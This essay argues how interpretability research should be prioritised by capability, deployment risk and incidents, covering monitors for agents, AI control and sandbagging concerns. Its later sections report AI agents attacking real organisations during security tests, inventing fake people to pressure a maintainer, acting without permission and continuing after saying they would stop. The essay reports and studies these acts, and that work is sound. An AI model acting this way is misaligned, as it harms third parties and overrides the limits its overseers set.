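Interpretability appears in Anthropic's plans only at the threshold for automated research. The company will consider that threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the rate of progress. Doubling means making two years of normal progress in one. If a normal year's progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in the scale of training, a year at the doubled rate would be equivalent to an 81-fold increase, because the gains multiply. Applying the doubling test requires an estimate of how fast progress would have been without AI's help, and people could easily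 disagree about that estimate.

A threshold this high is also a poor trigger for research. If understanding models takes years, work that begins when a model can replace the researchers will come too late. Anthropic accepts that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with lighter requirements, might be sensible. If a manager expects a dangerous capability in 24 months, and a method to detect its misuse would take 18 months to develop, the work has to start within six months, whatever models can do by then. Thresholds for research should therefore be lower than thresholds for safeguards, by a margin that depends on how long the research takes.

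The commitment behind the table's last row has also weakened. Anthropic says its column of company plans summarizes commitments it has made elsewhere, and the closest match for that row was the Roadmap goal on alignment assessments that it retired in October.

That retired goal contained a more useful rule than the table does. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company was to assess any model significantly more capable than those in its last Risk Report before public release. Interpretability was supposed to provide "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". Each large advance required a new assessment, so nobody had to define a single dangerous capability level. For models in internal use, the assessment could follow within a reasonable time, and a company official could approve temporary use before it was complete.

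Anthropic had high confidence in the other parts of the assessment but only moderate confidence in the interpretability part, and warned that interpretability work on a new model might not be finished before release. A rule like this needs to specify what happens in that case. If the company can release the model without the finished work, the threshold gives the interpretability team more to do but no influence over the decision.

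Repeated assessments can also make interpretability readings less reliable. Amodei recommends treating interpretability as a held-out test, meaning one that isn't used in training. If developers train a model to produce reassuring readings, the readings stop being independent evidence. Even without this, a little information about the test leaks into the model each time developers adjust the training process in response to a reading. A laboratory that examines every generation should therefore keep some methods back for the final assessment.

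### Which model to study

Allocating research by capability means prioritising the newest models at the leading laboratories, but most outside researchers cannot inspect these models' internals. The models also don't remain the most capable for long. Anthropic's August Risk Report covered Claude Mythos 5, and by November Mythos 5.2 had succeeded it.

Many interpretability tools work on only one network. A probe's direction, for example, is meaningful only in the network that supplied the training examples. When a new model replaces an old one, researchers usually have to train new probes, autoencoders and tools that describe activations, although they may be able to keep some if the developer only trained the old network further. If a team needs three months to build its tools and the model is the most capable for four, the team has one month to use them before a more capable model appears.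 The work may remain valuable if millions of people keep using the older model, but the reason for studying it is then its wide use rather than its capability.

Small open models avoid these difficulties. Other groups can download the same model and repeat the work, and a university can afford to compare it with 20 random copies or train dozens of variants with planted faults. But small models may not show the behavior researchers want to explain. Amodei writes that slowing down in 2023 to study alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

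In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours" (quoted in Henry 2026, *Unread, Not Unreadable*). These behaviours involve large models that act in complicated settings and reason at length. A method can therefore work well on one-line prompts to a small model and be useless for explaining why an agent broke a rule three hours into a task.

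A reasonable compromise is to study the smallest model that reliably shows the behaviour, then check the result on the most capable model available. Claude 3.5 Haiku was enough to test whether a model identifies Texas as an intermediate step when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Researchers may need a model much closer to the frontier to study how an agent hides a forbidden action in a long coding task. Budgets should include the final check from the start, because the group that makes a discovery on a small model often has no access to a large one.

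### Whether findings carry over

Interpretability methods have transferred between models more reliably than findings have. Sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders and the Jacobian lens have all worked on models from more than one developer. But one of the findings made with the lens, that a model identifies France as an intermediate step between champagne and Paris, held up less well in Qwen than in Claude. The two models belong to different families, so this doesn't show that size was the reason.

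The cleanest comparison across model sizes comes from image models. Cammarata trained versions of one network over a 300-fold range of sizes and found the neurons interpretable at every size. In a small version, a single neuron might respond to many kinds of car. In larger versions, that neuron split into neurons for specific cars. If language models behave similarly, a neuron that responds to deception in a small model may correspond to several narrower neurons in a large one, such as neurons for flattery, bluffing and concealed errors. An overseer who monitored only one of these would miss the other kinds of deception.

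Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and Chris Potts of Stanford considers it little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Even if neurons were readable, larger models would take more work to interpret because they use many more neurons per token.

Some findings probably fail to transfer to larger models because they were wrong about the small model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* links poor generalisation to rival explanations that fit a network equally well. Researchers may choose an explanation that fails in a larger model, and they could not have known this from their original data.

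Behaviour can also change between generations. Anthropic's August Risk Report lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". A trend that holds across five model sizes is helpful evidence about the sixth, but it would not reveal a sudden change at that size.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has turned these doubts into a research agenda, *Interpretability*. One problem it lists is whether lie-detection techniques scale from weaker to more capable models. AISI asks whether there are "universal lying mechanisms", without which no advanced system could behave deceptively. If researchers found one, they would have a principled reason, beyond past performance, to expect a detector designed around it to work on future models. A detector may also have learned to recognize false statements rather than an intention to deceive. AISI asks whether researchers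 can separate the two, since a model can sincerely repeat a common error or mislead using only true statements.

AISI's agenda also has a section on interpretability for future models, which identifies three obstacles. Current techniques are resource-intensive, they have known defects, and nobody knows whether they will still work if developers change how they build AI. For example, a sparse autoencoder's features can have "holes". Because of the sparsity penalty, a feature that seems to detect a concept does not activate on particular examples of it.

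Very capable systems may use concepts that no human has, so a person might find no pattern in the examples that most strongly activate a feature. AISI suggests testing methods on systems that are superhuman in a narrow field, such as chess, or on models trained on biological data. Researchers could then practise on superhuman concepts with few resources before a general system has them, and a chess program can do little harm.

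The other project concerns models that reason through repeated internal computation instead of in writing. Researchers usually name a feature after the words it is active on, but when a model takes many internal steps between two words, a given step may have no corresponding text. This is now an immediate problem because GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth.

A funder can improve the evidence by requiring applicants to develop a method on small models and then fix every choice, including the layer and the training examples. Someone else then runs the same procedure on a larger model and compares the results with those of a procedure developed specifically for that model. The choice of layer matters especially, as Anthropic's audit experiment showed.

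### What a capability score leaves out

Capability affects how much damage a model could do, but expected harm also depends on how likely the model is to misbehave. A more capable model can behave better than a less capable one, as GPT-6 Astra did in OpenAI's test of whether models stay within their limits. The test was narrow, but it shows that harm need not rise with benchmark scores.

Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI depends on how a model is used as well as on its capability. A model meets the threshold if people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access, and it has at least a moderate capacity for autonomy and subterfuge. A model that writes and reviews most of a laboratory's code might therefore qualify, while a more capable model on an isolated computer would not.

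The capability score may also be too low, because a model that suspects it is being tested might underperform on purpose. A manager who ranked models by that score would then assign researchers to the wrong one. AISI wants to know whether steering can bring out the abilities such a model hides. If it can, ranking models by capability would require some interpretability work.

Despite these objections, capability has the advantage that developers can measure it early. They can test a model's abilities during training, whereas records of use and incidents accumulate only after people have begun to use it. Abilities now confined to the most expensive models will also probably appear later in cheaper, more widely used ones. A manager planning research that takes two years has to anticipate future deployments, and today's leading models are the best available guide to them.

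### If research never catches up

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, has written that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. It is a rough judgement, but a little arithmetic shows what it could imply. Let s₀ be the share of a leading model that researchers understand now. Suppose that their knowledge doubles every u months, while the amount there is to understand doubles every d months as models grow. After t months the share is

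s(t) = s₀ × 2^(t/u − t/d)

Going from understanding 0.01% of a model to understanding half of it takes about 12.3 doublings. If researchers' knowledge doubles every six months and models stop growing, they need about six years. If the amount to understand doubles every year, they need about 12. If it doubles every six months, the share they understand never rises. Apart from Hilton's estimate, these numbers are invented, but with any others the share would still shrink each year if knowledge grew more slowly than the models.

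Understanding half of a model may be the wrong target, though. Amodei says that the race is not all-or-nothing, because each advance makes it possible to diagnose more problems. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind is more pessimistic but reaches a similar conclusion. In a post quoted in *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026), he doubts that any current research, including interpretability, will provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence, but he thinks that improving the safety of the systems that come before it "would be enough to justify investment".

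Nanda also expects interpretability to be better at demonstrating misalignment than at ruling it out. This favours looking for one convincing example of a serious fault in a leading model over trying to certify the model as safe. Amodei considers interpretability the most likely source of "smoking gun" evidence of danger, and such evidence would probably persuade more people if it came from a model close to release than from a small research model.

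AI might also speed up interpretability. AI agents already write descriptions of neurons and carry out audits, and AISI asks whether they could go on to diagnose and debug strange behaviour. In the formula, this would make u smaller as models improved, so gains in capability would help interpretability too. But researchers would increasingly depend on AI for evidence about AI. Anthropic warns that, once models do much of the research behind risk assessments, analysts should consider that a model may have manipulated key evidence. A budget for automated interpretability should therefore include checks by people or by unrelated models.

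### Slowing development

Researchers can also catch up faster if models improve more slowly. Suppose, as above, that knowledge doubles every six months and models double every 12. Doubling everyone's research output would at best double the share they understand, so researchers would reach the halfway point a year earlier. If models grew half as fast, researchers would reach it about four years earlier.

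In April 2025, Amodei had little hope of such a slowdown and compared resisting the market to stopping a freight train with one's toe. But he argued that restricting chip exports to China could give democracies a lead of one or two years, part of which they could use for interpretability. By September 2026, he was calling for a slower pace across the industry because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because of the attack on Hugging Face. He wrote that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to advance alignment.

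In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined five principles for legislation. One includes a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of later ones. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland estimates how much time this would gain. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that supports a much longer slowdown.

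| Measure | Estimated delay to full automation of AI research |
|---|---|
| A wait of 60–90 days after every model improvement, from January 2027 | About 2 months |
| A wait of 14 days, which Anthropic is adopting as an experiment, if it continued throughout | About 2 weeks |
| Anthropic's six-week delay to one large training run | 2–3 days |

The estimates are very uncertain, but they are much smaller than the year or two that Amodei hopes for. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's 14-day wait. If six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extreme capability, which Häggström calls an optimistic assumption, the 14-day waits add up to only 84 days.

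Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how much time safety research needs. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, longer than the US lead over China, and therefore favours pausing AI research and development and then negotiating an international slowdown. Amodei rejects a pause because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. His 2025 forecast for interpretability fits Lifland's position better. If the field needs until 2030–35, a few months will not be enough, and only the less ambitious work researchers can do in that time could justify a short wait.

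The wait could give researchers time to finish an assessment. Anthropic feared that interpretability work on a new model would take longer than the time available before release, but 60 to 90 days might be enough for a prepared team. The proposed restriction covers only the use of a model to improve capabilities, so safety researchers could use the new model during the wait. They would need access from the first day and tools they could adapt quickly, and someone has to fund both in advance. A government that legislates for a wait could also require the developer to complete a white-box assessment before it ends. Anthropic has promised to publish its own proposals on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, or to explain why it decided not to.

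## Allocating by deployment risk

Hospitals, banks and software companies rely on many models that fall below every capability threshold, and a ranking by deployment risk can still put these models first. A deployment here means one model in one job with a particular set of permissions, so the same model can appear on the list several times. Its expected harm over a month is

expected harm = N × p × C

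where N is the number of uses, p is the chance of a serious failure in one use, and C is the average cost of such a failure.

Suppose a strong new model writes product descriptions for online shops, while a weaker, older one makes payments for a bank's customers. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Stronger model, product descriptions | Weaker model, payments |
|---|---|---|
| Uses per month (N) | 50 million | 200,000 |
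| Chance of a serious failure (p) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Cost of one failure (C) | $200 | $25,000 |
| Expected harm per month | $10,000 | $500,000 |

The payments model ranks first by a factor of 50, although it causes only 20 serious failures a month compared with the other model's 50. The order would change only if the bank's estimate of p were more than 50 times too high. Where the harm is death or lost privacy, a manager may prefer to rank deployments within each kind of harm instead of converting everything to dollars.

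A deployment's expected harm can be large even when interpretability research would remove little of it. If a clerk who approves large payments would prevent 90% of the bank's $500,000 in expected monthly losses, and interpretability research would prevent a fifth of the rest, the research is worth $500,000 × 0.1 × 0.2, or $10,000 a month, so the bank should hire the clerk first.

### Listing permissions and what they can undo

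A manager can start by listing deployments and recording what each model may do without approval. *Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026) offers a scale that sorts an agent's actions by their likely consequences, regardless of topic. Low-risk actions mostly look something up, medium-risk actions create or change something within limits, and high-risk actions include logging in, sending messages to outsiders and running dangerous commands. A bank might rate some lookups higher, because it can reverse a wrong ledger entry but can't recall a customer's records once a stranger has read them.

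The last column to fill in is whether anyone could notice a failure without looking inside the model.

| Deployment | Permissions | Can someone undo a bad action? | Would outputs or records reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health adviser | Talks to patients | Often not, if a patient stays at home | Yes, the bad advice is in the text |
| Payments agent | Reads accounts, sends money | Sometimes, within hours | Usually, but perhaps after the money has gone |
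| Mathematicians' model | Runs calculations on an isolated computer | Yes | Mostly, since others can check the proofs |
| Agent that helps train the next model | Edits training code and data | Only until the next model is in use | Perhaps not, since sabotage can look like an honest mistake |

Internal evidence is most useful in the last row, where a good action and a bad one can leave the same record. It also helps when the record shows what the model did but not why, as when Claude Opus 4.6 reported its own answer to a sum instead of the tool's.

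The owner of the top deployment on the list may not be able to study it. *Rogue AI agents and the call for white box monitoring*, a forum post about the Barclays work, points out that firms using a closed model depend on the provider for internal monitoring. A bank in that position can switch to an open model, negotiate for the provider's internal readings, or remove the permissions that put the deployment at the top.

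### Models at work inside the laboratory

An inventory that counts only customers would miss some of the riskiest deployments. According to GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, AI companies use their own agents for safety research and for training new models, and they worry that a misaligned model could exploit this access, for example to sabotage efforts to understand AI's risks. Companies can start using a model this way well before they release it. During a pause in releases like Anthropic's, a model with no outside users may still write much of its successor's training code.

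A failure inside a laboratory can lead to later failures elsewhere. Suppose an internal agent introduces a fault into its successor that raises the chance of a serious failure by one in ten million per use. If people then use the successor a billion times, the fault causes about 100 additional serious failures. The internal agent might have done only a few thousand tasks, so its own usage would look negligible.

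GovAI examines the safeguard of offline monitoring, in which monitors review transcripts of what the agents did and people check whatever the monitors flag. This works better for actions that someone can still reverse when the flag arrives than for a corrupted training run, because the company may already have built on the result. It also depends on the transcript containing something suspicious, which is less likely if a model can plan without writing its plan down. A probe that reads activations while the agent is working could help with both problems, if it is reliable.

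Internal deployments are unusually easy for a laboratory's interpretability team to study, because the team has the activations, the logs and colleagues who know what each task was for. A foundation could pay for methods that laboratories apply themselves, or for outside reviewers if the laboratory gives them access.

### The legal duty to explain a refusal

Consumer lending is a useful test of the criterion because the stakes are high for the applicant and the law already requires explanations. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must send the applicant an adverse action notice giving its reasons. FedFin (2022), a policy analysis firm, explains that the lender has this duty under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act even when a vendor supplies the AI model.

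The regulator has since withdrawn its guidance on AI. In a circular, the CFPB (2023), the federal consumer finance regulator, said that lenders using AI could not pick reasons from a sample checklist if those reasons didn't accurately identify why the applicant was unsuccessful. In May 2025 it withdrew several guidance documents on AI-based refusals, according to WBK's *Federal Regulatory Developments*. The statute still requires the notices. A rule that took effect in July 2026 made three main changes to the regulation that implements the Act, and Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) does not list the notices among them.

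Applicants can ask for more under European law. In an Austrian case, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled that the customer is entitled to an explanation that makes it possible to understand and challenge the decision (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025). According to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025), the credit assessor must describe the "procedure and principles" so that people can understand which of their data it used. If the assessor thinks this would reveal a trade secret, an authority or court weighs the competing interests.

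A newer directive on consumer credit applies even when only part of the assessment is automated. Under the text reproduced by Lawplayer, the consumer can ask for human intervention and a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks. Huertas (2024), of the law firm PwC Legal, wrote that the directive applies in full from 20 November 2026, through each country's national law.

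The position under the EU AI Act is less clear. Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision that significantly affects them, and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in an annex to the Act. The trade association Leaseurope notes that the list includes assessing people's creditworthiness but excludes fraud detection.

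Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify these systems as high-risk. The amendment doesn't mention Article 86. A refused applicant could argue that the right already exists because Article 86 refers directly to the list, and a lender could answer that no system is legally high-risk yet. The amended Act also exempts most private systems put on the market before 2 December 2027, unless their design later changes significantly. The dispute matters less than it seems for credit, because Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

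### What a customer needs and what a safety case needs

Evidence that helps a refused applicant can be useless to someone judging the system's safety, and vice versa. The applicant wants to know which facts counted against them and whether those facts were right, while the person judging safety wants to know how often and how badly the system fails across all applicants, and what it might do in untested conditions.

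Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 people and sends each a letter giving an accurate reason, and 2,000 of the letters cite a short time at the current address. If most of those 2,000 people are recent immigrants who would have repaid, the system has a serious fault that someone can find only by comparing the letters and following up the outcomes. The July rule in the United States removed regulatory provisions that supported liability for such unintended effects on a group, so lenders there now have less legal reason to look for them.

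Safety evidence is equally unhelpful to a loan applicant. A probe's output, such as a 0.8 probability of deception, gives the applicant nothing to dispute. Natural language autoencoders produce descriptions that are easier to read, but these can include invented details, and a lender that copied one into a refusal letter would be giving a false reason.

Work on explaining decisions to customers also attracts money differently from work on reducing failures. Amodei says that not being able to see inside models is a legal barrier to using them in mortgage decisions, and he wrote in 2025 that Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage in industries that value explanations. Lenders therefore have their own reason to pay for customer explanations. A public funder who ranks proposals by expected harm should check that one about "explainable credit" would also reduce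 failures.

### Whether lending needs an opaque model

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, would avoid the problem by using models that people can understand from the start. In *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, an interview with Scallan (2026), she rejects the belief that complicated models must be more accurate. She argues that the data for loan decisions, predictions of criminal risk and many healthcare problems are too noisy to support that complexity.

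If a lender tests a model on 10,000 past loans and the model misjudges 10% of them, chance can move the measured error rate by about 0.3 percentage points in either direction. A complex model that looks 0.2 points better than a simple one may therefore not be better. Rudin and collaborators have proved, under general conditions, that this kind of noise lets simple models perform as well as complex ones.

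Many different models usually fit the same data about equally well, and statisticians call these models the Rashomon set. When the set is large, it often contains simple models and models that meet a fairness requirement, so a lender can choose one with little or no loss of accuracy. Income may also matter a great deal in one good model and hardly at all in another, so an accurate account of why one model refused a loan doesn't prove that income predicts repayment.

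Rudin's experience with New York's power grid suggests that simple models are also easier to correct. A black-box model had recommended repairs that made no sense. When Rudin's team switched to simple models, the power company's engineers could see what was wrong with the models and the data, and accuracy rose above the black box's best.

A simple credit model's decisions are also easy to explain. If a scorecard deducts 40 points for two missed payments and 15 for a short credit history, the lender can see the main reason for a refusal in the calculation, without tracing a circuit or training an autoencoder.

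Rudin's argument covers prediction tasks, where a model turns a table of facts into a forecast. It doesn't extend to general-purpose language models, because no scorecard can summarise a contract, talk to a customer and fix a payment program. But a bank that uses a language model for those jobs can still leave lending decisions to a scorecard. The language model could extract an applicant's income from payslips for the scorecard to use. Staff can check the extracted figures against the payslips, which is much easier than working out why a language model refused a loan. Before funding research on a high-risk deployment, a manager should ask whether a simpler model could take over the risky step.

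### A monitor for a bank's agents

For jobs that do need a language model, Tatsat and Shater's own method examines the model's activations just before an agent acts. It averages them over the last 32 tokens at several layers, converts the averages into sparse autoencoder features and passes these to two probes. One predicts whether the next step needs a tool, such as a market-data lookup or a payment function. The other predicts whether the action will be low, medium or high risk. Software could then allow the action, send it to a person for review or block it.

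The analysts tested the method on two open models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and Google's Gemma 3 27B, using public records of agents at work. The risk probe for GPT-OSS was 90.3% accurate, but a program that always answered "low" would have scored about 89%, because 876 of the 987 test actions were low risk. The probe's results on high-risk actions are more useful than its overall accuracy. It identified 49 of the 69 high-risk actions and labelled 17 of the other 20 low risk. A bank that reviewed only medium- and high-risk actions would have missed those 17.

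The other probe did better relative to chance. When the researchers replayed agent tasks, GPT-OSS failed to use a tool in 34.2% of the steps that needed one, and the probe flagged about three-quarters of these omissions. But in the main test, it wrongly classified 225 of the 966 steps that didn't need a tool as needing one.

Probes trained directly on the activations were more accurate than those trained on autoencoder features in the main test, as in Google DeepMind's earlier comparison. Tatsat and Shater accept the lower accuracy because they want an auditor to see which features caused a warning. Some of the feature labels would help an auditor. In Gemma, the strongest risk features concerned passwords and logins. In GPT-OSS, the top five included password generation but also "motivation / overcoming challenges", from which an auditor would learn little about why the monitor had stopped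 a payment. Tatsat and Shater also tested whether removing leading features changed the warnings, but this covered only ten steps per model and examined how the monitor works rather than what makes the agent act.

The analysts didn't compare the probes with a simpler baseline. They used groups of keywords to assign the risk tiers, so ordinary software that holds each requested action and searches it for the same keywords might match the labels better than any probe. Internal monitoring would be worth using for actions that look routine, such as a normal-sized payment to an account that a fraudster controls, but the test data don't label such cases. *Rogue AI agents*, another post about the work, acknowledges that the probes may partly recover text the model has just read, and that models might learn to game a monitor that decides whether they can act.

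This is a promising prototype for a high-risk use. The next grant should fund a test that compares it with a keyword filter and with a monitor that reads the agent's text, using harmful actions that look harmless.

### Where the ranking can mislead

The formula needs a value for p, which nobody knows for rare catastrophes. If a model has completed n independent uses without a catastrophe, we can be 95% confident only that the chance per use is below roughly 3/n. Suppose a model has completed a million uses without a catastrophe, in a job where one would cost $10 billion. If p is at the upper limit of 3 in a million, the expected harm over the next million uses is $30 billion. If p is one in a trillion, it is $10,000. Both values of p fit the record, and the payments model's expected harm of $500,000 falls between the two results, so which model ranks higher depends on a guess about p.

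Even the upper limit assumes that future uses resemble past ones, which is false if a model behaves well until it gets some new access. Amodei argues that opacity itself makes it hard to know how dangerous models are. Research that showed whether a model has the means to hide a plan could narrow the range for p, which would make it valuable even if it prevented no failure directly. Until that range is narrower, a manager can list possible catastrophes separately, ranked by how bad and how irreversible the worst outcome is, and rank everything else by expected harm.

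Uses also change after release. A company may buy a model to draft letters and, six months later, let it send them. The chance of failure depends on both the model and its setting, and it can change a lot between settings. In the Barclays replay, GPT-OSS made an unnecessary tool call in 7.7% of the steps that needed none. On a second benchmark with different tools and instructions, the rate was 56.3%. Part of the difference probably comes from how the two tests work, but an estimate from the first setting would have been badly wrong in the second. Managers should revise the ranking whenever a model gets new permissions, without waiting for the annual review. They should also be wary of year-long studies of uses that may end sooner.

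A list of current deployments leaves out uses that don't exist yet. Amodei observes that companies keep AI out of many high-stakes financial and safety-critical jobs because they can't set limits on its errors. N is zero for those jobs, so research that would make AI safe enough to use in them scores zero, however large the benefit.

Research that helps every deployment a little has a similar problem. Suppose 200 deployments each have an expected harm of $500,000 a month, and a better probing method would reduce that harm by 1%. The total benefit is $1 million a month, four times that of a project that halves the harm in one deployment. But each owner would gain only $5,000 a month and has little reason to pay for the research. The Barclays analysts benefited from shared work of this kind when they used autoencoders that other researchers had already trained and published. A manager can correct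 for the bias by adding up a project's effect over every deployment on the list before comparing it with other projects.

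## Allocating by incidents

Ranking by incidents starts from failures that people have already observed, so it doesn't require guessing how often rare failures happen. For example, in July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AISI each disclosed that AI agents had acted against real organisations during security tests.

Priority should go to incidents whose cause is still unknown and that could recur with worse results. The damage an incident did is a poor guide to how much research it deserves. If a payments agent pays an invoice twice because a programmer left out a check, the programmer can add the check, and an interpretability team has nothing to explain.

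### From a transcript to a cause

An investigation of a model's behaviour has six steps:

1. Preserve the record. Investigators need the full transcript, including the model's written reasoning and its tools' replies, and the exact version of the model. They can usually do without stored activations, because running the same model on the same text recreates them.
2. Re-run the model from the point of decision. If it makes the same choice in 90 of 100 re-runs, the choice reflects a tendency. If it does so in two, the original run was unusual.
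3. Vary the context. Investigators change one thing, such as the evidence that a target is real, and compare how often the model goes ahead.
4. Read the activations for relevant information that the model didn't write down.
5. Propose a cause, in the model's training or its situation, that predicts something nobody has checked yet.
6. Test the cause by intervention, for example by training a copy of the model without it.

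Anyone who can give the model an edited transcript can do the second and third steps. Reading activations requires deeper access, and usually only the developer can test whether the cause lies in training.

### Three break-ins during security exercises

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 30 July, was the first public account of Anthropic's cases. In each case, a model was doing an exercise that required it to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a practice system. The model had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. Anthropic's follow-up, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), appeared in September and examined why the models attacked real systems.

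| Model | What it did | What re-runs showed | What activations added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database | Evidence that the systems were real changed what it wrote more than what it did | Weak signs of unwritten doubt |
| An unreleased research model | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system, then stopped on recognising a real company | It stopped in only 5.5% of re-runs | Weak signs of rationalisation |
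| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, in four separate runs | Notices that it lacked permission deterred it | None reported |

In July, Anthropic said the models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. In September it withdrew this explanation, which had relied on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence on its own, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly made that judgment in its reasoning for only about 1% of its actions.

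The researchers then re-ran Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to its plan. When they added evidence that the internet was real, the share of re-runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It went ahead in about 45% of re-runs with or without this evidence, so a mistaken belief can't be the whole explanation. A line stating outright that the host was on the public internet stopped the original plan every time, so the model wasn't simply indifferent to whether the target was real. In 22% of these re-runs, though, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

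A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of re-runs when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

Opus 4.7's behavior looked similar, but it responded to different information. It acted against the company in about 69% of re-runs, and a record showing that the business was real made almost no difference. A notice forbidding access reduced the figure to about 23%, and nearly all of those cases involved only reading. A firmer note from the operator reduced it to zero. Clear limits on Opus 4.7's permission would therefore have helped far more than better evidence that the business was real.

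The research model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of re-runs, which makes its original decision to stop less reassuring. If every ten actions brought an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have an even chance of stopping within about 120 actions. If the same reasoning kept leading it to continue, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

### What reading the activations added

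The re-runs did not establish whether Mythos 5 had unwritten doubts. To check, the researchers used natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words, and a simpler tool called the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. Where the model described its surroundings as simulated, the lens detected words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model's reasoning mentioned a simulation (19%), the autoencoder descriptions indicated that something was real, although the surrounding text did not.

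The 19% is hard to interpret because the tool may invent details and because "real" is ambiguous. One description mentioned a "real" checkout page that had loaded, which might mean only that the page worked. It would help to run the same tool on a truly simulated exercise, because if "real" appeared just as often in those descriptions, the finding would mean very little.

The evidence on the research model has a similar weakness. In 210 answers, the model said it would not proceed against a real target and then carried on anyway. The descriptions showed stable signs of rationalisation in 10 of these answers, and no reliable signs in answers where the model chose to stop. But the model chose to stop in at most 15 answers to the same question. Even if rationalisation were equally common when the model stopped, a sample of 15 would contain no cases of it about 48% of the time.

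Anthropic calls the Mythos 5 readings "weakly suggestive" and inconclusive on their own. It trusts written reasoning and answers to questions more, because researchers have more experience interpreting them, although its July explanation shows the danger of taking them at face value. The re-runs contributed more to this investigation than the activations did.

Doubts that a model doesn't write down would still matter for oversight. When Anthropic tried one of its transcript monitors on the incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. Removing the reasoning from the monitor's input raised the figure to about 50%. This change needs almost no resources, so any proposed probe for unwritten doubts should have to outperform it.

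### Looking for the cause in training

Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5 before release, one of them with impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It released the version trained without these tasks because staff found it much more usable. After the incidents, researchers took a copy saved midway through training and trained it further with a broader set of these tasks. Its average score on a 10-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, fell from about 5.2 to 2.8. The released model scored about 4.1.

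This is the assessment's strongest evidence about causes, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and observed the result. Anthropic now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake, but it has not found a single root cause. Milder forms of biased reasoning appeared in training but didn't become more common as it went on, so training probably wasn't rewarding them directly.

Anthropic has since expanded this training and added exercises with no permitted solution to its pre-release tests. It has also installed monitors that halt a run when a model unexpectedly reaches the internet, and set conditions for partners who test models without the usual safeguards. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings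 were simulated, so it is difficult to say how they would behave on real systems.

### The UK test

AISI's case began on 28 July, when its security team noticed unusual data transfers, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. This time the internet access was deliberate. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports the problem in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented several people to press its maintainer to approve it. The maintainer didn't accept the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

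*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reported AISI's own inquiry. The researchers edited the summary of earlier work that the model relied on, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four additions, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but even with all 16 it still attacked in every run. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped it in 22 of 25 runs.

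These results look worse than Anthropic's, where one plain statement stopped Mythos 5. The difference may be due to where the information appeared. AISI put it in a summary and then let the model work for up to 50 turns, while Anthropic put its statement in the latest tool output. Anthropic's reminder lost more than half its effect within three turns.

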